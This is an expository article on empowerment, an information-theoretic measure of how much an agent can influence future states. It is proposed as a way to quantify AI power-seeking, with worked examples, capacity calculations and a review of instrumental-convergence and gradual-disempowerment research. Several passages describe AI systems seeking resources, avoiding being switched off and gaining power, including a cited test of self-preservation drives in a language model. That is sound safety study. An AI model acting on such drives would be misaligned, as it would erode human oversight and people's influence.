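# Empowerment, with and without feedback, as a measure of power-seeking

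## Agents, channels and the idea of power-seeking

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into the states that follow them. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, for actions fixed in advance, and hoped to apply it to creatures with almost nothing in common. Salge, Glackin and Polani repeat their examples in *Empowerment* (2013), which are a bank balance, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the sugar around a bacterium. An agent with more money, higher rank or more sugar can do more, and an observer can see this without knowing what the agent wants to do.

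Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, are interested in empowerment because they want to quantify power. It is harder to judge whether empowerment is the right measure, and doing so requires some terms from reinforcement learning and information theory.

### The loop of observation and action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe its basic setup in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. An agent makes decisions, and everything outside the agent is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number.

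A *state* is a description of the environment that must include everything from the past that affects the future. This requirement is the Markov property. When it holds, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Real agents often see only part of the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they may then need memory, or a running estimate of what they cannot see.

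Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and joints usually lie outside the agent. The choice of boundary matters when measuring power because it determines what counts as an action.

Their small example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go home and recharge. Searching runs the battery down with some probability, which the textbook leaves as a symbol. With every such probability set at one half, the robot's world looks like this:

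| Battery now | Action | Battery at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High or low, with probability 1/2 each |
| High | Wait | High |
| Low | Search | Low with probability 1/2; otherwise the battery dies, someone rescues the robot, and the level is high |
| Low | Wait | Low |
| Low | Recharge | High |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; more general policies may also depend on what happened earlier. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and it lets the robot react to what it finds. "Search, then recharge" is a plan fixed in advance. It can go wrong in this world because half the time the battery is still high after the search, and recharging is not an available action in that state. The *horizon* is the number of steps under consideration. With a horizon of one, the robot acts once and only the next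 battery reading is considered; with a horizon of twenty, it can search and be rescued many times.

The table leaves out the rewards. In the textbook, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue, and these rewards define its goal. Other rewards would give it a different goal, perhaps even to be rescued, without changing any line of the table. Empowerment is calculated from the table alone, so it does not depend on the rewards.

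### Entropy, information and capacity

The other half of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), in which Claude Shannon worked out how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry.

*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has only 0.469 bits, because a bet on tails is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. With n possible outcomes the entropy is greatest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n.

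Shannon illustrates the use of entropy with a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.75 bits. A code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter in a long message, while the obvious code uses two digits for every letter.

Knowing one thing can reduce uncertainty about another. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. *Mutual information* is the amount that the knowledge of X removes:

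I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. Mutual information alone therefore does not show which of two things in the world influenced the other, or whether a third influenced both. Salge and colleagues deal with this by supposing that someone sets X from outside and watches what happens to Y.

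A channel is anything that takes an input and returns an output, with fixed probabilities of each output for each input. How much information gets through depends partly on the channel and partly on how often the sender uses each input. *Channel capacity* removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of the input probabilities p(x)

Capacity is therefore a property of the channel and doesn't depend on how the channel is being used. Shannon's first example is a teletype with 32 symbols, which has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol even when nobody is typing.

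The standard example with noise is the *binary symmetric channel*. The input is 0 or 1, and with some fixed probability the channel flips it. Let that probability be 0.1. Whichever symbol goes in, the output is then like the biased coin above: it comes out right nine times in ten and wrong one time in ten. So H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits however the sender behaves. The only thing left to maximise is H(Y), the entropy of the output, which cannot exceed 1 bit and reaches it when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is

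1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per use.

That is well below the 0.9 that most people would guess. Shannon explains the gap with a channel that carries a thousand symbols a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Information gets through at 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten expected errors, because the receiver does not know *which* ten symbols are wrong. If the output has nothing to do with the input, half the symbols still come out right by luck. Mutual information is then zero, whereas counting correct symbols would give 500 bits a second. A channel that flips *every* symbol has a capacity of one full bit per use, since a receiver who knows about the flipping can undo it.

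Shannon also proved that, by coding long messages suitably, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as desired, and that no code can do this above capacity. A thousand uses of the channel with error rate 0.1 can carry about 531 bits reliably. This guarantee applies to many uses of the same channel, which suits a telephone line better than an agent that faces a given situation once. For the agent, capacity is better read as a score for the situation than as a guarantee about any one attempt.

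The soda-can robot is also a channel once its starting battery level is fixed. The input is its action and the output is the next battery reading. From a low battery, it can wait and stay low, or recharge and become high, both with certainty. The action fully determines the next reading, so the capacity is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible readings. From a high battery, it can wait and stay high, or search and end up high or low with equal probability. The best input is to search 40% of the time, which makes the output low with probability 0.2. The output entropy is then 0.722 bits, of which 0.4 come from the randomness of searching, leaving a capacity of 0.322 bits. (Searching half the time would give 0.311.) Over one step, the robot therefore has about three times as much capacity with a low battery as with a high one. Capacity depends on which readings the action can reliably bring about,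 regardless of which reading is better.

### Two reasons to want a measure of power

Worries about AI and power come in two forms, and they concern opposite sides of the relationship between AI and people.

AI systems may try to get power. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Money, computing hardware and not being switched off would help both a system that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to corner the market in stamps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this idea in 2012. He argued that achieving any of several intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

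Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this argument infers from the claim that power *would help* with many goals that many agents *will pursue* it. But agents usually have several goals at once and may not be willing to sacrifice the others for power. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He identifies a further step, from pursuing some power to pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses its own. He doubts that existing arguments, including the theorems some researchers have proved about instrumental convergence, establish this step.

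*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper on the OLMo-3 language model, takes a similar view of the logic. It treats the thesis as true only under some conditions, and argues that recent criticism leaves the safety concern in place but changes what the evidence has to establish. The paper tests the model on six kinds of task based on the classic drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A second model, acting as judge, scores each response between 0 and 1, and the headline figure is the share of responses that pass a cut-off of 0.5. This method tests for power-seeking behaviour but does not measure how much power the model has.

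The other worry is that people could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and their say over what the economy produces shrinks with their income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. People might even grow richer for a time while losing influence.

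*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of language models, adds an earlier stage. Before people compete with AI systems acting alone, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working without AI while their output drifts away from human values, humans have already lost control of important work that they still nominally do. The paper distinguishes this from deference, since someone who follows an AI's advice has not necessarily lost anything. This makes the loss hard to infer from behaviour.

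In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) argue that recognising an AI that is amassing power requires being able to measure power, and that avoiding gradual disempowerment requires tracking the power people still have. They compare two measures. One scores a person's situation by the chance of attaining each of a range of goals if the person pursued it. The other is empowerment, which makes no reference to goals.

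Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That works for a telephone network, which has to carry whatever customers choose to say. But people usually care about power because of what someone might do with it. Can a quantity defined without reference to goals measure power, and can it show that an agent *seeks* power?

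The answers depend on distinguishing three things that people often conflate when they talk about powerful AI. Power held is what an agent could bring about from its current position, whether or not it ever acts. Influence exercised is the difference its actual behaviour makes to what happens. Power sought is a tendency in that behaviour to gain or keep power, as a means to something else or for its own sake. A caretaker with a key to every room holds a fair amount of power over the building, exercises hardly any influence on a quiet night, and may never have sought that power.

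## Open-loop empowerment: influence through actions fixed in advance

The first version of empowerment measures what an agent could bring about by picking a plan and carrying it out blindly. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, pointed to Othello, a board game in which it generally pays to have more moves available. Counting moves is too crude for most purposes, though. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything, while an agent with two actions that reliably lead to two different results has some. They therefore replaced the count with a channel capacity:

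E(s₀) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s₀), over all choices of p(a₁, …, aₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions and Sₙ is the state after the last of them. Each sequence of n actions counts as a single input symbol, so an agent with five actions available at each step and a horizon of five steps has 3,125 symbols to choose from. Only the final state counts as output. *Open-loop* means that the agent commits to the sequence before it starts and ignores whatever it sees on the way.

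In the original definition, the output is the agent's sensor reading. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that the reading and the state are interchangeable if the agent can see the whole state. The examples below mostly assume that it can.

### Why the agent may choose anything

An agent's actions normally depend on what it observes, so they can correlate with later states without causing them. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) avoid this problem by imagining that the agent's controller is removed, leaving an "empty shell", and that an independent random source chooses the actions instead. Any correlation between that source and later sensor readings must then come through the actions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls setting a variable from outside in this way an intervention.

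The maximum in the formula selects the random source that gets the most information through. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this distribution "a device for scoring the state". It does not predict or recommend actions, and Salge and colleagues stress that even an agent that tries to maximise its empowerment does not choose its actions from it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between what an agent could do and what it does. A hiker on a peak could walk down any of many trails, so the peak has high *potential* empowerment, which is the paper's name for the capacity. A hiker who wanted only potential empowerment would climb up and stay there. If the hiker actually goes down different trails on different days, that behaviour has high *effective* empowerment.

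*Active Inference* (2026) objects that the choice of actions is not entirely free, because an agent with an objective will use only some of the available action distributions. The paper proposes "true empowerment" as a measure of what the agent can do within those limits. This smaller number would be better for predicting what happens, but it seems worse as a measure of the power an agent holds, because it counts unwillingness to act as inability. A caretaker who would never open a safe still has the key, and the safe's owner would be right to take that into account, especially if the caretaker's intentions might change.

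### Counting what the agent can reach

In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the final state, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. Empowerment is the largest value this entropy can take, which is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps.

Klyubin and colleagues start with an infinite grid on which the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which gives 5 cells after one step (2.32 bits of empowerment), 13 after two (3.70 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits).

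The two-step case also shows what the maximisation does. There are 25 sequences for 13 cells, and five of them lead back to the start, while only one leads two cells due north. An agent that used all 25 equally often would reach the start more often than any other cell, and would transmit only 3.54 bits. To reach 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences with probabilities that make every cell equally likely.

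Now put a box on the grid. If it won't budge, it blocks some routes, and an agent next to it can reach as few as 58 cells in five steps instead of 61. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, then the position of the box becomes part of the outcome, and empowerment nearby rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 combinations of agent and box. Nobody had to tell the formula that boxes are useful. (An agent that can't see the pushable box gains nothing from it, since the final reading is the same wherever the box ends up.)

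The best-known early example is a maze of ten by ten cells with walls between some of them. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell for four horizons. Raising 2 to the power of their figures gives the number of cells within reach:

| Steps | Lowest empowerment (bits) | Highest empowerment (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
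| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

With one step, empowerment is lowest in dead ends, where the agent can only stay or go back. With ten steps, the agent can reach most of the maze from the best cells and less than a quarter of it from the worst.

They then compared the ten-step values with the average length of the shortest path from each cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average paths. This is surprising because ten-step empowerment depends only on the next ten steps, while the average path depends on the whole maze. The relationship can't hold everywhere because, as Salge and colleagues note, a world may change completely just beyond the horizon. In 2013 nobody could say in general when the local value would be a good guide to the global one.

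### Noise, and how to compute the maximum

Counting destinations fails when the agent can't be sure where it will end up. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses cells of slippery ice, from which the agent could reach several destinations but can't choose between them, so its empowerment there is low. The usual way to compute the capacity in such cases is an iterative algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

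The algorithm can be worked by hand for the soda-can robot when its battery is high. Waiting keeps the battery high, and searching leaves it high or low with equal probability, which gives a channel capacity of 0.322 bits over one step. One round goes as follows.

1. Guess the action probabilities, say 1/2 for waiting and 1/2 for searching. The battery then ends up high with probability 0.75 and low with probability 0.25.
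2. Score each action by how much its outcomes differ from this average. The score is d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], where the sum runs over the outcomes s. For waiting it is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. For searching it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits.
3. Average the scores, using the guessed probabilities as weights. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information under the current guess and so a first estimate of empowerment.
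4. Multiply each probability by 2 to the power of its score, which gives 0.667 for waiting and 0.577 for searching, and rescale so that they add up to 1. The new guess is to wait 53.6% of the time and search 46.4%.

(Salge and colleagues write the factor in the last step as exp(d), which goes with natural logarithms. With bits it is 2 to the power of d.)

The new guess gives 0.317 bits. Further rounds lower the share of searching towards 40% and raise the estimate towards the true value of 0.322. At every stage the capacity lies between the average score and the highest one, so the first round already places it between 0.311 and 0.415. The starting guess must give every action some probability, because each update multiplies the old probabilities and a zero would stay zero.

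At the optimum both actions have the same score, 0.322 bits. An action's score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, of its outcome distribution from the average one. The algorithm has found the average distribution whose greatest distance from any action's distribution is as small as possible, and empowerment is that distance. Ji and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for a version in which the agent may react along the way and the final moment is random. They show that empowerment is then the radius of the set of reachable futures. This makes precise the old idea that empowered states are central, though the centre is among probability distributions and needn't be the middle of any map.

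The algorithm is quick for two actions, but with five actions and ten steps it must score 9,765,625 sequences. Long horizons in noisy worlds require approximations.

### What the agent knows about where it is

All of these calculations take the starting state as given. Salge and colleagues call the result *state-dependent* empowerment and distinguish it from two versions for agents that know less.

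Suppose that in half of all houses pushing a switch up turns the light on, and in the other half it turns the light off. The action is to leave the switch up or down, and the outcome is whether the light is on. For any given wiring, the action determines the outcome, so state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. But for someone who doesn't know which kind of house they are in, the light is equally likely to be on whether they leave the switch up or down. The action then carries no information about the outcome, so *context-free* empowerment is 0 bits.

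In between are agents with a clue. If a label on the switch describes the wiring correctly nine times in ten, then for someone who has read the label the switch is a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.1. Its capacity is 0.531 bits, and this is the *contextual* empowerment. The general rule, with the contextual and state-dependent values averaged over the situations that may arise, is

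context-free ≤ contextual ≤ state-dependent.

Extra knowledge never lowers the value because the agent can always ignore it. The person who knows nothing about the wiring physically affects the light as much as the person who knows everything, and has 0 bits rather than 1 only because they can't steer the effect. Anyone using empowerment to measure power therefore has to say whose knowledge the calculation assumes, since an observer with a full model of the house would calculate 1 bit for both people.

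In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to test whether an agent can discover the relevant context for itself. The robot tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. From time to time the researchers put a book there. They then used simulated evolution to search for a two-state memory that would raise contextual empowerment as much as possible. Where knowing about the book made a substantial difference, the best memories raised empowerment nearly as much as direct knowledge of the book would have. These memories in effect detected the book, although the researchers had not built any information about it into the search. The experiment was only a proof of concept, with one robot and 1,000 actions.

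### Climbing

Empowerment assigns a number to each state but does not specify how an agent should act. The simplest way to derive behaviour from it is to act greedily. At each step, the agent predicts the result of each available action, computes the empowerment of each resulting state and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. Empowerment then serves as an *intrinsic motivation*, a drive that needs no external reward. In the maze, such an agent leaves dead ends and heads for junctions.

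Klyubin and colleagues tested the method on a standard problem in control theory, balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force. For each state, they calculated how each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes would affect the pole's angle, which they divided into 101 bins. Once the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero. The greedy controller kept the pole upright, though its instructions did not mention balancing.

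Some states in which the pole leaned but was swinging back towards the vertical had 0.07 bits more empowerment than standing still and upright. An experimenter could start the system in one of these states, but the agent could not reach them by itself, so it balanced the pole upright.

An agent whose only objective is empowerment seeks power for its own sake. It also avoids destruction without a separate instinct for survival, because death has zero empowerment if all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead. In one of Ji and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that maximised empowerment over time first fetched a key that unlocked other areas and then went to the middle of the room. Fetching the key before having a use for it is a reasonable small-scale example of the behaviour that worries people about instrumental convergence.

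But keeping a pole upright doesn't show that a controller is maximizing empowerment. A controller with an ordinary reward for keeping the pole upright would also do so, and an observer who saw only the pole could not tell the two controllers apart. Similarly, a high empowerment score at some state doesn't show that the agent went there *because* of the score.

Greedy climbing also has practical limits. The agent needs a model of its surroundings before it can start, because it must predict what its actions do. Curiosity, another well-known intrinsic motivation, drives an agent to acquire such a model, but an empowerment maximiser will stay in a familiar place as long as it has plenty of options there. Greedy climbing also gives the agent no direction when everything that would affect its options lies beyond the horizon, because all the neighbouring states then score the same. For example,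 an agent on the endless grid that is too far from the pushable box to reach it within n steps has no reason to walk towards it.

### Three hypotheses, and the evidence for them

Salge and colleagues sort the claims behind empowerment research into three hypotheses about why the measure might matter outside a grid. They say the work up to 2013 is not conclusive for any of them.

The *behavioural* hypothesis is that organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximising their empowerment. Death is too rare and too late a signal for an animal to learn from it what to do in every situation, so evolution might have given animals a general preference for having options. The early simulations could show only that maximising empowerment produces lifelike behaviour, which is weak evidence about real organisms.

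Researchers have begun to study empowerment in people. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them into as many as 720 objects. Players favoured combinations that made more combinations possible. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, had adults and children play Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a set goal. In both age groups, players who progressed further also had higher empowerment.

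It is unclear how strong the evidence from Crafter is. Lidayan and colleagues summed one-step empowerment over all the states in a player's record and treated anything the player had not tried as unpredictable, so trying more things can by itself raise the total. Progress also correlated with the variety of states that players visited, and the researchers did not train an agent on empowerment for comparison.

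The *evolutionary* hypothesis is that natural selection tends to increase organisms' empowerment. Senses that detect nothing the animal can affect, and movements whose effects it can't perceive, use energy and should disappear, like the eyes of cave fish. In the main experiment, Klyubin and colleagues evolved the sensors of a simulated agent near a signal source. Close to the source, the best sensors were blobs that gave the agent's position. From a distance of 12 cells, they were arcs that gave only the direction of the source. Because empowerment was the fitness function, the experiment shows that selecting for empowerment produces sensible sensors, but not whether selecting for survival increases empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe the test still needed, which is to evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment increases.

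The *AI* hypothesis is that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that helps with a wide range of later tasks. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) applies this idea by using empowerment to train an agent before it has a task. The balanced pole and the maze are encouraging examples, but researchers chose both, and in both the states with high empowerment happen to be ones people already thought good.

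Ji and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt. They consider an agent that has a set of skills, learns its reward only after arriving in a state, and then uses whichever skill earns the most reward. If the world has finitely many states and the rewards are random, with no state favoured over another, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the information that its skills carry about the future (in nats, about 1.44 bits each).

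However, the guarantee is only a lower bound, and it does not rank states. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a state with two reliable options has more empowerment than a state with three unreliable ones, yet the latter state is better for adapting to a random reward. If the rewards favour particular states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. The same can happen in continuous worlds, where an agent may have countless distinguishable options of nearly equal value. They conclude that the hypothesis is not true in general.

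The founders of the programme anticipated part of this. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out the state somebody wants unless that state is highly empowered. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of wanting the pole to fall to the right. The task is easy and legitimate, but their controller would always work against it. They argue that upright is still the best position in which to wait for instructions, because the pole can fall either way from there but cannot get up again once it has fallen.

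This defence works for an agent that has no goal yet. An agent with a goal must usually give up options to make progress towards it, as a predator does when it commits to chasing one animal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani include this trade-off in the measure by allowing only distributions of action sequences that achieve a required level of expected reward. Raising the requirement can only remove distributions from the maximisation, so the agent's empowerment either stays the same or falls.

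## Directed information: measuring influence when agent and world react to each other

Open-loop empowerment leaves out agents that react to what they observe while acting. Such an agent's later actions depend on earlier states, so a correlation between its actions and the states may come from influence in either direction.

### An agent that only copies

Suppose a fair coin flip determines each minute whether a light is on or off. An agent watches the light and has a switch that isn't connected to anything. Each minute, just before the flip, the agent sets the switch to match the light's current state. If Aₜ is the switch's position in minute t and Sₜ is the light's state after the flip, then Aₜ = Sₜ₋₁.

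Over three minutes, the first action copies the starting state, which is already known, and the next two copy S₁ and S₂. Someone who read only the record of the switch would know S₁ and S₂ exactly. The mutual information between actions and states is therefore 2 bits, and over a hundred minutes it would be 99 bits, even though the agent never influences the light.

Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, explain why mutual information doesn't measure influence correctly when actions can respond to states. Mutual information is a sum with one term for each state, and each term includes what all the actions reveal about that state, even those taken after it. A later action can't have caused an earlier state, but it can reveal the state by copying it. They quote the information theorist James Massey: "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity."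 Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, found the same problem in computer security, where secrets and an eavesdropper's observations can influence each other during a computation.

### Leaving out the actions that come too late

Massey's solution, published in 1990 and building on work by Hans Marko, was to drop the later actions from each term. The *directed information* from actions to states over T steps is

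I(A₁…A_T → S₁…S_T) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

where t runs from 1 to T and the starting state s₀ is known throughout. Ordinary mutual information is the same sum with all T actions in every term.

For the copying agent, every term is zero. For example, the term for S₃ takes S₁ and S₂ as known. The first three actions are copies of s₀, S₁ and S₂, so they add no information about S₃.

Directed information depends on the order of events within each step. In *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013) consider a copier that reacts instantly, so that Aₜ = Sₜ. Massey's formula then gives the full entropy of the states. For the light, that would be 3 bits of "influence" in three minutes. They correct the definition by including only actions early enough to affect the state in question.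 A simpler solution, used here, is to number the steps so that Aₜ always comes before Sₜ.

What happens to the 2 bits of mutual information? They belong to the influence of the light on the agent. The probability of a whole run is a product in the order of events: the chance of each action given everything before it, times the chance of each state given everything before it. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this product divided by p(actions) × p(states). The fraction separates into two parts:

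- for each state, p(sₜ | actions up to t, earlier states) / p(sₜ | earlier states)
- for each action, p(aₜ | earlier actions, earlier states) / p(aₜ | earlier actions)

The average logarithm of the first part is the directed information from actions to states. The average logarithm of the second is the directed information from states to later actions. So

mutual information = influence of actions on states + influence of states on actions.

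This is the conservation law that James and Peter Massey published in 2005. For the copying agent it reads 2 = 0 + 2.

An unreliable switch shows both kinds of influence at once. The light follows the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise. In the first minute, the agent sets the switch by tossing a coin, and in the second minute it sets the switch to match the light. The first action carries 0.531 bits to the light, which is the capacity of this channel. The second action copies the light's state, which is still uncertain by 0.469 bits given the first action, so 0.469 bits pass from the light to the agent. The total mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

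Although the light still follows the switch nine times in ten, the second action adds nothing to the agent's influence in this calculation, because anyone who had seen the light could predict that action with certainty. Directed information counts only variation that originates with the agent and then shows up in the world. Derpich and colleagues prove more generally that if everything entering the loop on the agent's side is deterministic, the directed information from the agent's signal to the world's is zero, whatever systems lie in between.

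This is a serious limitation, because a zero can mean that the agent is powerless, as with the disconnected switch, or just that it is predictable. A thermostat that always turns on the heating below 18 degrees may keep a house warm all winter, but its realised influence, the directed information that its actual policy generates, is zero bits. The same holds for any trained agent that follows a fixed, deterministic rule and acts only on what the observer can also see.

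### From influence exercised to influence available

Capacity removes this ambiguity. *Directed-information empowerment* is the largest directed information that any feedback policy could generate from a given starting state:

C_T(s₀) = max I(A₁…A_T → S₁…S_T | s₀), over all feedback policies

The maximum is still zero for the disconnected switch, but it is positive for the thermostat's heater, because a different controller could turn the heater on and off in ways that would detectably change the temperature.

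The definition comes from Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which later papers usually date to 2011. Capdepuy sorts the ways of using several actions in a row by whether later actions may depend on what the agent has observed since it started, and by whether the output includes the observations along the way or only those after the last action. He credits Klyubin with reaching an equivalent quantity, without knowing of Massey's work, by adding an external source of information to the model.

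Capdepuy defines the capacity with feedback but tells readers they can safely skip that section, and the rest of his thesis considers only single steps or actions without feedback. His closest worked example has the same structure as the light switch with unknown wiring, so it shows the value of *context*, which the agent has before it acts. It doesn't show that feedback, which arrives while the agent is acting, raises empowerment.

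Tatikonda and Mitter give a better reason to accept the definition. They prove that directed information gives the highest rate at which a sender who sees a noisy channel's past outputs can transmit reliably. They replace each codeword with a *code-function*, a rule for choosing what to send next given any record of past outputs. The sender picks the rule before starting, so the choice of rule can't depend on the outputs, and ordinary mutual information between the rule and the outputs can be used again. For an agent, a code-function is a policy. Directed-information empowerment is then the most that an observer who sees every state could learn about which policy the agent picked.

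### One step at a time

In a Markov decision process whose state the agent can see, the maximum over all feedback policies can be computed one step at a time, even though the number of policies grows much faster than the number of action sequences.

Each term of the directed information is a difference between two entropies: the uncertainty about Sₜ given the earlier states, minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions up to t are known as well. By the Markov property, the second entropy depends only on Sₜ₋₁ and Aₜ. The first depends on the policy only through the probability of each action given the states so far. The agent therefore gains nothing by also basing its choice on its own earlier actions. Nor does it need to remember earlier states, because two histories that end in the same state with the same number of steps left present it with the same problem. This gives

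C_T(s) = max over p(a) of [ I(A; S′ | s) + Σ p(s′ | s) C_T₋₁(s′) ]

with C₀ = 0. Here S′ is the next state, and the sum is the expected empowerment over the remaining steps. Since p(s′ | s) depends on how the agent acts, the best action probabilities have to balance information now against a good position for later.

The soda-can robot has to make this trade-off. With two steps to go and a high battery, it could still search 40% of the time, the best choice for a single step, and get 0.779 bits in all. But searching sometimes drains the battery, and a low battery gives the robot more control at the next step. The optimum is to search 57% of the time. The first step then carries 0.292 bits instead of 0.322, but the total rises to 0.807. Repeating the calculation gives:

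| Steps | High battery (bits) | Low battery (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 5.43 | 6.43 |

In *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) derive the same recursion, first for a fixed policy and then for the best one. (A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it.) They solve it by extending the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm so that each action's score includes the information the action is expected to make available later. For a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of ten steps, the recursion requires solving 1,000 one-step problems with five actions each, whereas the open-loop calculation must consider millions of action sequences from every cell.

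They tested the method on where to put a firehouse in a city laid out as a grid. The usual solution is the block with the shortest average distance to all the others. In a city without fences, that block also had the highest directed-information empowerment. In a city with fences, the maps of average distance and empowerment looked similar. As with the maze in the open-loop case, this is encouraging, but comparing patterns in two cities doesn't show that the measures generally agree.

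Their version applies the recursion to an endless horizon without discounting later steps, so the total grows without limit wherever the agent never loses its influence. The robot's value, for instance, eventually rises by 0.585 bits with every extra step. The growth rate does settle, however, and the gap between the two battery levels approaches 1 bit. Tatikonda and Mitter use a long-run average instead.

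In a deterministic world, the recursion counts *sequences* of states, many of which may end in the same place, so Tiomkin and Tishby are too loose when they also describe the maximum as the number of states that the agent can reach. On the endless grid, the cells within two steps give 3.70 bits, but the 25 sequences of cells that lead to them give 4.64. Someone who can change a light switch once a minute has 60 bits of directed-information empowerment over an hour, although the light only ever has two states. That is a reasonable measure of how long a message the person could blink to a neighbour, but it seems less convincing as a measure of power unless the order of events matters in its own right.

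### Plasticity: influence in the other direction

The conservation law has a term for the influence of the world on the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use this term in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* to define *plasticity*, an agent's capacity to change its behaviour in response to what it observes. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

Massey's formula compares two sequences of the same length that start together. Abel and colleagues generalise it to arbitrary windows of time, so that one can measure, say, how much Monday's actions influence Friday's observations. With Oᵢ for the observation at step i, the information from the actions in steps a to b to the observations in steps c to d is

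Σᵢ I(A_a, …, A_min(b,i) ; Oᵢ | A₁, …, A_a₋₁, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from the larger of a and c up to d. Everything the agent did before its window opens, and every earlier observation, goes into the condition. Otherwise something that happened on Sunday might determine both what the agent does on Monday and what it sees on Friday, and the formula would mistake this for influence.

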